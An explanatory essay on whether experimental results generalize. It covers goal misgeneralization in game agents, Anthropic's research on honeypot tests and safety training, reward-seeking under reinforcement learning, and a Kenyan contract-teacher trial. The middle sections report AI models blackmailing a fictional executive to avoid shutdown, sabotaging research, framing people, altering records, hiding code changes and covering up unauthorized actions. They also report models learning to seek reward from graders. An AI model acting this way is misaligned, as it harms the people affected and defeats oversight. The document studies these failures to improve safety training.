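The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If both kinds of agent finish 98 percent of standard levels, a success has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.98 = 1. Each success therefore multiplies the developer's odds by 1, so if she started at 4 to 1 in favour of the coin, or 80 percent, she is still at 4 to 1 after a thousand successes.

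The thousand successes are strong evidence that the agent can play the game, because an incompetent agent would have failed much sooner. But they make both of the developer's hypotheses more likely in the same proportion.

Now suppose she puts the coin on a side platform, away from the route to the end. Say that an agent with the intended goal would collect it 95 percent of the time, and one that runs right would touch it by accident 5 percent of the time. These are invented figures, but they show how much a single distinguishing situation can do:

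| What she observes | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the coin | Probability of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 successes in standard levels | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The agent collects the coin on the platform | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 76 to 1 | 99% |
| The agent misses the coin on the platform | 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 | 4 to 19 | 17% |

Each row starts from the original odds of 4 to 1.

How much she learns depends on where she puts the coin. If she places it at random, an agent that runs right may collect it more than half the time, as the random policy did in the Aligned AI experiment. With that policy's rate of 55.5 percent in place of the 5 percent above, one success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.555, or about 1.7, and raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. A miss is more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 9. Moving the coin can therefore produce strong or weak evidence,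 so readers of a test report need to know how often an agent with the proxy goal would have collected it.

The same reasoning applies to trials of development programmes. Under either of Cartwright's descriptions, the Tamil Nadu project would succeed again in another district where mothers control the food. Planners would have learned more from trying it in a single district where grandmothers control the food.

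If standard levels can't change the odds, the answer depends entirely on the starting odds, and 4 to 1 in favour of the coin was probably too high. Koch and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to produce a proxy goal if the proxy is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent signs of progress. Moving right is about as simple as a goal in this game could be. In another of their experiments, agents earned reward for opening chests, which used up one key each. After training in mazes where keys were scarce, the agents were placed in mazes with plenty of keys, where they went out of their way to collect them all, including those they couldn't use. They may have come to favour collecting keys because it happens more often than opening chests.

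A distinguishing situation also tests only between the goals it was built to tell apart. Success on the side platform would be strong evidence against "run right", but no evidence against "go to anything yellow" if the coin is the only yellow object there.

### Training on the largest shortfall

Training data often contains a few distinguishing situations among many ordinary ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied whether those few are enough, and how to create more, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).

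The paper first defines two kinds of level using an intended goal and a proxy goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than some amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. The definitions deliberately ignore whether policies that are best for the intended goal are also best for the proxy, because they are meant to show only whether a level ever penalises pursuing the proxy.

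In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In CoinRun with a fixed coin, α was 0.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its average score over the training levels, but in practice training stops short of the maximum. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the coin has been moved in one training level in 1,000, and an agent that always runs right scores 0 in levels with a moved coin and 1 in the rest. Its training average is 0.999, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this agent. If the coin has been moved in nine out of ten levels in deployment, the agent's average falls to 0.1.

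The paper's first theorem generalises the example. If α is at most ε, the margin by which training may miss the maximum, some policy passes training but in deployment pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than β × C short of the best intended score. In the proof, the policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. Whether training produces such a policy depends on which policies the learning method tends to find, which the theorem does not address.

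The alternative is to look at the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy in a level is how much better the best possible policy would have done:

regret = best possible score in the level − the policy's score in the level

In the example, the agent that runs right has an average regret of 0.001 but a regret of 1 in the level with the moved coin. Minimax regret training aims to minimize the policy's largest regret in any level. It can be pictured as a game between the agent and an adversary that chooses the levels. As long as the agent pursues the proxy, the adversary does best by choosing distinguishing levels, so the agent has to train on them.

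Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing those with the lowest scores. Some mazes have no solution, so every agent scores 0 in them and learns nothing. An adversary that minimized scores would keep choosing these mazes. Their regret is 0, because the best possible score is also 0, so an adversary that maximized regret would avoid them.

The second theorem is much stronger than the first. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable also scores within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level or if the adversary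 is imperfect.

### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, but the dish could also be elsewhere. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. For each kind, they trained agents with either no distinguishing levels or a share of them between one in 100,000 and one in ten. They judged how well the agents generalized by their scores on distinguishing levels.

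With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the corner and chest mazes until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing, but with the dish, 1 percent was enough. Koch's team had got good results in CoinRun with 2 percent, so there seems to be no safe share that developers could carry over from one game to another.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high. The simpler of the two methods tested samples new levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and trains the agent on those in the store. As the agent gets better at a stored level, its regret there falls and another level replaces it. The more advanced method also makes small random changes to stored levels to produce similar ones. In most experiments, distinguishing levels became far more common in the store than in the original mix.

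With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10 percent. The best combination did well in all three mazes even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. However, it relied on a program that solved each maze and calculated the best possible score exactly, which developers would not normally have.

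Without that program, the methods used the highest score the agent had achieved in a level as their estimate of the best possible score. This worked badly with keys and chests, where the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. An agent that collects unnecessary keys seldom gets a high score by luck, so the estimate stays too low and the regret looks small. The estimate is therefore likely to be wrong in the same levels where the agent's goal is wrong. More capable AI systems might estimate the best possible score more accurately, and the paper suggests they would make better adversaries, but the experiments don't test this.

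The simpler method also needs some distinguishing levels in the original mix, because it can only reuse levels it has sampled. The advanced method can still find them when the mix contains none, if its random changes can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The researchers ruled out such changes in the main experiments. When they allowed these changes, the method could prevent misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the mix.

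### Who thinks of moving the coin?

Koch's team moved the coin because they already suspected what would happen. Minimax regret is attractive to a developer without such a suspicion because nobody has to name the proxy goal, only notice that the agent could have scored better. In this respect it resembles the pilot that Bangladesh's government wanted.

But the second theorem covers only the levels that the generator can produce. The designer had to decide that the position of the cheese could vary. If the generator could only put cheese in the corner, the worst-case regret of a mouse that runs to corners would be 0, and the guarantee would hold but be useless. The designer no longer has to guess the proxy, but still has to guess what might change. This is easier because one can list things that vary in the world without knowing which of them an agent relies on, though the list is never complete.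 Shah and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, which a designer listing possible variations in skin might not have thought of.

Minimax regret training also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. This is trivial in a maze, where the agent is always rewarded for reaching the cheese. But a developer who trains a language model on more varied conversations has to decide what a good answer is in each new kind of conversation, and may get some of them wrong.

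Other researchers, at Aligned AI, tried to find the ambiguity after training by letting an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded situations in training, and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then only had to choose between two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 72 percent of levels, compared with 59 percent for the standard agent. A cautious version that pursued both goals without asking anyone to choose got it in 65 percent. The method didn't require anyone to think of the proxy in advance, but it did require levels with moved coins. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper reports results for this one game.

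An agent could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that this improved results in CoinRun. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the request tended to come only after the agent had already gone wrong. That state did not seem to represent the coin at all. If it didn't, a moved coin would not look unfamiliar to the agent.

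Predicting the proxy from an agent's training would be better still. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, many of them first on one object and then on another. They tested each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent, and goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. A simple model of the training history predicted the choices well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

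Their agents tended to go by shape more than by colour. In an earlier, smaller test of the same kind, Koch's team offered a yellow star and a red gem to an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem. It nearly always went to the star, so it was going by colour. The two studies used different objects and different mazes, and either difference might explain the disagreement. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new agent will follow the same feature as an old one.

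## Safety training in conversation and behaviour with tools

In the coin game, agents learned to run right because the coin had always been on the right. Similarly, nearly all the safety training of Claude 4, a family of language models from Anthropic, consisted of conversations in which a user typed a request and the model typed an answer. The finished models could also use tools, programs that a model operates itself, for example to read a company's email and send replies. The models sometimes behaved much worse when they had tools.

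The misbehaviour was discovered in honeypot tests, staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described the first of these tests. In the best-known scenario, a model reading company email learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and models from other developers did too. The people were fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments when it published the tests.

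*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a longer and more technical account with the same title. It describes what Anthropic's researchers thought had gone wrong and reports tests of several ways to correct it.

### Where the blackmail came from

A language model first learns to continue text by reading an enormous amount of it, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it further to be a useful and well-behaved assistant. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

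1. The safety training accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. The behaviour spread from other parts of the later training, such as those meant to make the model more capable.
3. The safety training had gaps. It never taught the model how to act in such situations, so the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining.

They think the third is largely responsible. On this account, the model was trained on a good deal of science fiction in which the AI behaves badly, so it treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as such stories usually go.

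Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when the AI was named Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on taking itself to be Claude, which makes the name something like a support factor. The name was not enough by itself, because the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

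The researchers also found that they could reduce misbehaviour by adding machine-written stories about well-behaved AIs to the text the model was first trained on, without changing the later training. When they put several versions of a smaller model through further safety training, misbehaviour fell in all of them, though in the version that had received no special preparation the fall was slight and stopped early. If safety training had been rewarding the misbehaviour, more of that training should have increased it.

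This is fairly good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the further training used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. It left out the tasks that teach a model to write software or solve problems, so it could not test whether those tasks encourage blackmail. The success of the stories doesn't settle the matter either, since a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem.

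If the third explanation is right, Claude's failure differed a little from that of the coin agents. The coin agents learned a definite rule in training and kept following it in the new levels. Claude's conversational training seems to have had too little influence once tools were involved, so Claude fell back on older habits. In both cases, more training of the same kind would not have helped much.

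### Training on scenarios like the test

The obvious remedy was to train the model on the kind of situation in which it had failed. Kutasov's team had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypot tests. Each gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system or preventing its own shutdown. In one, an AI that assessed damage to fishing boats was about to be compared with a competitor, and staff emails suggested tampering with the competitor's diagnostics.

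The team collected Claude's responses and used another model to discard any in which Claude misbehaved. That left about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate these examples and ran three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent, although in every training example the AI had declined an opportunity very similar to those in the tests.

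Next, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about its values while it wrote the example responses, then deleted those instructions before training. The most effective set told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, be open about what it was doing, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The AI in the resulting examples still declined the bait, but it was more likely to discuss why. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of examples, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1 percent.

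The number of examples does not explain the difference. When the team cut each dataset to 8,000 examples and repeated some of the measurements, the results were similar.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

In the team's best dataset, which contained no honeypots for the AI, a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the model learns to imitate a thoughtful answer.

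In one example, a security specialist for a power grid complains that attackers move faster than the people who must approve any large defensive measure, and asks whether automatic systems should have more freedom to act. An earlier automatic response had cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused the earlier failure and whether approval could be faster, and suggests letting automatic systems take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve the drastic ones.

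Only 3 million tokens of such advice did as well on the honeypots as the 85 million tokens of scenarios written to resemble them:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI declines and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
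| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader test, ahead of the models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios. For this test, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, in which AI systems look for many kinds of bad behaviour. The test was held out, meaning it was unlike anything the training was aimed at. Anthropic says that training on test-like scenarios could greatly reduce blackmail without improving results on the held-out assessment.

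Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that the company trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because successive models differ in many other ways.

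### What a score on a dissimilar test is worth

Suppose a developer thinks safety training is equally likely to have had a general effect or a narrow one, limited to scenarios like those in the training data. A model would pass a test resembling those scenarios about equally often in either case, so a pass leaves the two possibilities about equally likely. Similarly, the coin agents' successes in standard levels could not show which goal they had learned.

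Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a general improvement would pass a dissimilar test 60 percent of the time and one with a narrow improvement 10 percent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, which raises the probability that the improvement is general from 50 to 86 percent. A failure has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, which lowers it from 50 to 31 percent. A failure changes the probability less because even a general improvement may not extend to every dissimilar situation.

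The blackmail test resembles the training of a model that has practised on thousands of honeypots, but not that of a model that has practised only on giving advice. A blackmail rate of 1 percent is therefore stronger evidence that safe behaviour generalises if the model was trained on advice than if it was trained on test-like scenarios. For the same reason, a perfect score on these tests is weaker evidence about Haiku 4.5 than about Opus 4.5. Training on a test also leaves the developer with one fewer way of noticing a general problem, and Kutasov and colleagues call test-like training risky on these grounds.

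However, the advice was not completely independent of the tests. To produce it, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and Claude derived principles and dilemmas from it. The training and the tests therefore differed in who faced the dilemma and whether the AI had to act, but they were about much the same moral problem. The experiment is good evidence that lessons can carry over from advising to acting, but weaker evidence that they carry over from one moral problem to another. The broader assessment matters more for that second question.

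A test can also lose value more subtly, when researchers use it to choose training data. The team tried many versions of its datasets and kept those that did well on the honeypots. Even if no training example resembles a honeypot, this favours datasets that happen to suit that test. Economists have a similar worry about researchers who try many statistical models and report the one with the best result. The obvious protection is to hold back another test until after choosing the dataset.

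### Are reasons the mechanism?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training examples mattered more than the actions. Their best evidence is the fall from 15 to 3 percent, since the AI declined the bait in both sets of examples. They also suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

After training on advice, the model wrote differently in the blackmail test. Without such training, models that chose blackmail often called it an "ethical gray area" and then decided that their goal came first. The model trained on advice listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown on the grounds that the company's leaders had the right to decide it.

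But the experiment changed more than the reasons. The extra instructions called for openness, respect for rules and deference to human decisions, so the resulting examples may also have differed in values, tone and actions short of taking the bait. In the paper's printed example from this set, the AI finishes its assigned work, documents the problem and looks for a proper channel to raise it. The example produced without extra instructions is less thorough, but the AI still gives a reason, saying that sabotage would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compared examples with more and less discussion of ethics, which also differed in whatever else the instructions changed.

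How the advice was written is another clue. Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it, and wrote an answer with extra instructions encouraging it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. It then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 2 percent when the researchers skipped revising the dilemmas, a difference that could easily be chance, but it rose to 19 percent when they skipped rewriting the answers.

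That is barely better than the 22 percent the model started with. So the dilemmas themselves, and the switch from acting to advising, achieved almost nothing without the last step. The unrewritten answers were already the product of instructions to follow the constitution, and presumably many of them gave reasons. If so, giving reasons was not enough, and something about the rewritten reasons or recommendations made the difference. (The rewriting was also Claude Sonnet 4's own work. The model evidently could produce the better answers when it had the constitution in front of it, and training made it more likely to act that way without it.)

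"Examples with ethical reasons" is a more useful description of the cause than the safer "better data", because it could turn out to be wrong. If "better data" means whatever data improves behaviour, no experiment could count against it, and a developer in another laboratory would not know what to write. Cartwright's complaint about economists who explain all behaviour by utility applies here too.

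A direct test would remove the reasons from the rewritten answers while changing the recommendations, length and tone as little as possible. If misbehaviour stayed near 1 percent, the reasons were not responsible for the low rate. A second version could replace the ethical explanations with equally long practical ones, for instance about cost or legal liability. If these worked as well, the benefit would come from explanation in general.

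One of the team's variations suggests an additional mechanism. Misbehaviour fell further when the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals in front of the well-behaved responses used to train the AI. The reasons in those responses may not have changed, but the situation had. An AI given an ordinary instruction can behave well simply by doing what the instruction suggests, whereas following the ruthless instruction and behaving well call for different actions. This makes the example a distinguishing situation, like a coin placed away from the end of the level.

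The "reasoning" in these datasets consists of explanations that a user would see, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning before an answer. A model could learn to write such explanations without relying on them when it acts. The lower misbehaviour rates are evidence that more than the wording changed, but they don't show that the stated reasons produced the better choices.

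### Tools that nobody needed

The tool experiment tested the idea of a gap in coverage more directly. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4's base model some initial training, then used reinforcement learning on several mixtures of safety tasks. In the original tasks, a user asked for something harmful or tried to trick the model into helping, usually with short background instructions or none.

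To alter the tasks, the researchers left the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools the model could use. They also added longer and more varied background instructions, some of which described circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable. The tools were useless for the request, and every conversation included a human. Even so, models trained on a mixture including these tasks improved faster on the honeypot tests.

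A plausible explanation is that tools had been a sign that a situation differed from safety training, but stopped being one once they also appeared in ordinary refusals. This would resemble the coin game result, where agents that had seen the coin in a few different places also found it in others.

The effect was modest. The paper's introduction reports that the change substantially reduced misbehaviour, but its results section describes only a "small but significant" gain in the rate of improvement, which need not mean a better final result. The tools and the new instructions were also added together, so the gain may come more from the instructions than from the tools. The difference matters to anyone hoping to copy the method, because adding a list of unused tools is far easier than writing thousands of varied backgrounds.

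### When variety favours the wrong strategy

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that safety training should be diverse. Their documents, conversations and reinforcement learning were very different kinds of material, and each brought a further improvement. But variety in reinforcement learning can arguably encourage a different problem.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that, whether or not it is what the developers wanted.

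If a developer spreads 10,000 practice attempts over 10 tasks, the model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn a separate trick for every task. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only 10 attempts at each, so a trick that works in one task has little chance to develop. But the model can still practise working out what the grader wants in all 10,000 attempts, and that can become a habit.

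A trait can spread in this way even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates the spread with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. When each response has a fixed trait score, the equation is

change in the average level of the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 10 percent of a model's responses mention the grader (s = 1) and the rest don't (s = 0). If a training step multiplies the probability of responses that mention the grader by 1.9 and of the others by 0.9, the share that mention it rises from 10 percent to 0.1 × 1.9 = 19 percent. The covariance is 0.09, which equals the increase in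 the share. The increase is the same whether mentioning the grader caused the success or merely accompanied it.

In the paper's simulations, the trait developed differently across runs with the same reward curve, so a developer who tracked only the reward would have missed the difference.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model to work out when variety in training tasks would favour reward-seeking. In the model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to the task, and practice at one task partly carries over to others. Reward-seeking tends to prevail as the number of tasks grows, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The number of tasks required rises roughly as a power law as the starting rate of reward-seeking falls, so each tenfold drop in that rate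 multiplies the number by about the same amount.

The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task does not help a model that is reasoning about reward. In practice, a model that seeks a high grade on a mathematics problem still has to do the mathematics. A reader of the essay objected that the extra reasoning might then use computation without any benefit, and that training would not favour it. Another comment was that arithmetic also works across many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

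Honesty and concern for the user can also be general strategies. Variety in training makes narrow rules less successful, but it does not determine which general strategy replaces them. To separate "do what is right" from "do what the grader rewards", training needs situations where the grader is wrong or the model has reason to think that nobody is grading. Otherwise both strategies earn the same reward, however many topics and tools the training includes. Situations where the grader is wrong are also the most dangerous ones to train on, because they reward the wrong behaviour.

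The experimental evidence for this worry is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and some other authority, such as its users, preferred another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, and either result could be the exception. Neither experiment tested the prediction itself, because neither varied the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of computing fixed.

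The prediction also applies to only part of Anthropic's programme. In the experiments, the model learned from the advice by imitating written answers, so no grader scored its own answers during that training. The tasks with unused tools did involve reinforcement learning and are closer to the case the theory describes. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training encouraged this.

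### How far the improvement reaches

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their three honeypots cover particular scenarios and that a score of zero on them does not guarantee the same result in others. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Their experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, so there is little systematic evidence on whether the methods work as well in larger ones.

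In a follow-up to the original honeypot study, Anthropic researchers explored a broad range of simulated workplaces where an AI's failure could plausibly do harm, and still found frontier models misbehaving. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting on their behalf. None of these is blackmail, so a model could do any of them and still score perfectly on the original test.

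Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, whose team studies the internal workings of Claude, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions incidents outside simulations in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

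The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team reported the best of many datasets, while Lindsey was describing what often happens, and the first attempt at test-like training also generalized poorly. A developer who has just designed a new kind of safety training should probably expect poor generalization until a test unlike the training data shows otherwise. Even copying a method that has worked calls for caution. A laboratory could reproduce the dilemmas faithfully and still lose nearly all of the benefit by not having Claude rewrite its advice, as the 19 percent that remained without that step shows.

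## Contract teachers in Kenya and the question of who delivers

In 2010 a charity and the Kenyan government each began placing extra teachers in state primary schools on the same contract. A lottery decided which schools each would serve. By October 2011, pupils in schools served by the charity had learned more than pupils in schools without an extra teacher, but pupils in schools served by the government apparently had not. The trial provides unusually direct evidence on whether a programme's effect depends on which organisation delivers it.

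### What earlier trials had found

A contract teacher works for a fixed term, outside the civil service and for much lower pay. Hiring one makes classes smaller. It may also improve the teaching, because a school can replace a contract teacher who does badly, and a teacher who wants another contract has a reason to work hard.

Economists measure effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the usual spread between pupils' scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found in *Contract Teachers* (2013) that an extra contract teacher in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh raised scores by 0.16 SD in maths and 0.15 SD in language over two years. The contract teachers were absent 18 percent of the time and the civil-service teachers 27 percent, although the civil-service teachers earned five times as much.

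Duflo, Dupas and Kremer's *School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios* (2015) studied a programme in western Kenya that gave school committees money to hire an extra teacher at a quarter of normal pay. The contract lasted a year, and renewal depended on performance. First-grade classes shrank from 82 pupils to 44, and the new teachers were absent one day a week less than the civil servants, according to an early version of the paper. Pupils of contract teachers scored 0.21 SD higher than pupils of civil-service teachers. But existing teachers put in less effort once help arrived, and about a third of the new posts went to their relatives. Duflo and colleagues found that giving parents more power over the school reduced both problems.

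### The same contract from two employers

In 2009 Kenya's government announced that it would pay for contract teachers across the country. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues ran a trial during the pilot phase, described in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). They chose 192 crowded state schools in 14 districts, covering all eight provinces, and sorted them into groups of three similar schools. In each group, a lottery gave one school a contract teacher managed by the Ministry of Education, one a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision Kenya, and one no extra teacher.

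Both employers required the same teaching certificate, and in both cases the school's management committee judged whether the teacher's work was satisfactory. Contract teachers earned $67 or $121 a month, while civil-service teachers earned $261 on average. For both employers, the researchers also varied who did the hiring and whether the committee was trained to oversee the teacher, and they did so in the same way.

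| | Charity | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on test scores, unadjusted | 0.15 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Effect adjusted for schools' starting scores | 0.18 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Months with a contract teacher, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Average delay in pay | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers present on the day of a visit | 73% | 63% |
| Teachers who felt the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

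The contrast in test scores depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the two programmes differ by only 0.03 SD, which could easily be chance. The government's schools happened to start 0.14 SD above the schools that got no teacher, while the charity's schools started 0.04 SD above them. If the government schools' lead was 0.14 SD at the start and 0.12 SD at the end, their extra teachers had no positive effect on test scores.

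Adjusting for an unlucky draw is normal practice. Bold's team looked for signs of tampering and found none, and the draw used coloured balls from bags. But the first round of tests missed 16 schools and mostly covered different pupils from the last round. Without that first round, the test scores provide little evidence that the employer mattered. Even with the adjustment, the gap of 0.16 SD is significant only at the 10 percent level. The gap is larger and a little more certain when the researchers compare each school's results before and after.

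### Places, people and pay

The lottery makes it unlikely that differences between places explain the gap, since both employers worked in the same districts. But contract teachers may suit western Kenya better than the rest of the country. If so, the earlier result would be a poor guide whoever did the hiring. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues 2013), an earlier version of the study, tests this by checking whether the effect varied with the number of other schools nearby (a rough sign of how easy it is to find teachers), the number of pupils per teacher, or the school's starting scores.

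In the charity's schools, none of these made a significant difference. In the government's schools, the programme seemed to do better where scores had been low, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers measured school quality by national exam results. They concluded that geography gave little reason to doubt the earlier trial. That seems fair for large differences, but with 64 schools per employer, the estimates are too imprecise to exclude differences of 0.1 SD.

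The government's recruits were also no worse on paper than the charity's. A fifth had post-secondary education, compared with 2 percent of the charity's. Two thirds of the government's recruits were friends or relatives of a teacher or committee member, against 37 percent at the charity's schools, which resembles the favouritism in western Kenya. But neither education nor connections had a significant relationship with pupils' progress. The charity may have attracted more dedicated people in ways that a questionnaire misses. Bold and colleagues think this unlikely, because each teacher's contract was with the school and World Vision had no record of running schools.

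Unfilled teaching posts don't explain the gap either. The government's schools had a contract teacher for slightly fewer months, but after adjusting for that, the researchers still estimated that having a government contract teacher for the full 17 months had an effect of about 0.03 SD, compared with 0.24 SD for a teacher hired by the charity.

Administration explains more of the gap. Officials in Nairobi often could not confirm the identity or bank details of teachers hired locally, so salaries came late. Pupils made less progress where the delays were longer. If the delays caused this, the extra month that government teachers waited would account for about a third of the gap. Schools with monitoring visits also seemed to do better, but that relationship was too uncertain to rely on.

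### What the teachers believed

Under political pressure from outside the ministry, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers in October 2010, four months after the trial began and before it had produced results. The World Bank had similarly expanded the Bangladesh nutrition project before its evaluation was complete. The national teachers' union saw cheap temporary staff as a threat. It sued, protested in Nairobi and held a national strike, and in 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent civil-service jobs.

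The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those employed by the government might reasonably have expected it to lead to permanent jobs for them too, which would have given them less reason to fear losing their temporary ones. Teachers employed by the charity had no reason to expect this. In interviews after the trial, 38 percent of the government's contract teachers said that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of the charity's, though the government's teachers had been no more likely to join the strike.

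Bold and colleagues then looked at which teachers had encountered the dispute. In the government's schools, pupils gained about 0.3 SD less if their contract teacher had been in contact with the union, and about 0.26 SD less if one of the 18,000 worked at the same school. Neither made a difference in the charity's schools. Among teachers who had encountered neither, the gap in pupils' gains between the two employers was about half as large.

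This is suggestive evidence at best. It comes from interviews with 111 teachers, no lottery decided who met the union, and both results are significant only at the 10 percent level. The survey question was also about the union, so the belief about dismissal is the researchers' inference. A referee proposed another reading: earning far less than the colleague in the next classroom may feel more unfair when the same employer pays both. (If the government's teachers did expect permanent jobs, they were no more successful than the others in getting them. Afterwards 42 percent of them had one, and 47 percent of the charity's teachers.)

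If Bold's team is right, teachers throughout the trial had the same written contract but differed in their beliefs about whether it would be enforced. In Cartwright's terms, the implementer supplied a support factor, a threat of dismissal that teachers took seriously. The earlier trial in western Kenya could not have shown that the threat's credibility mattered if nearly all its contract teachers believed the threat. Like the success of the nutrition advice in Tamil Nadu, its result fitted two descriptions of the cause: "a teacher on a renewable contract" and "a teacher who expects to keep the job only by teaching well".

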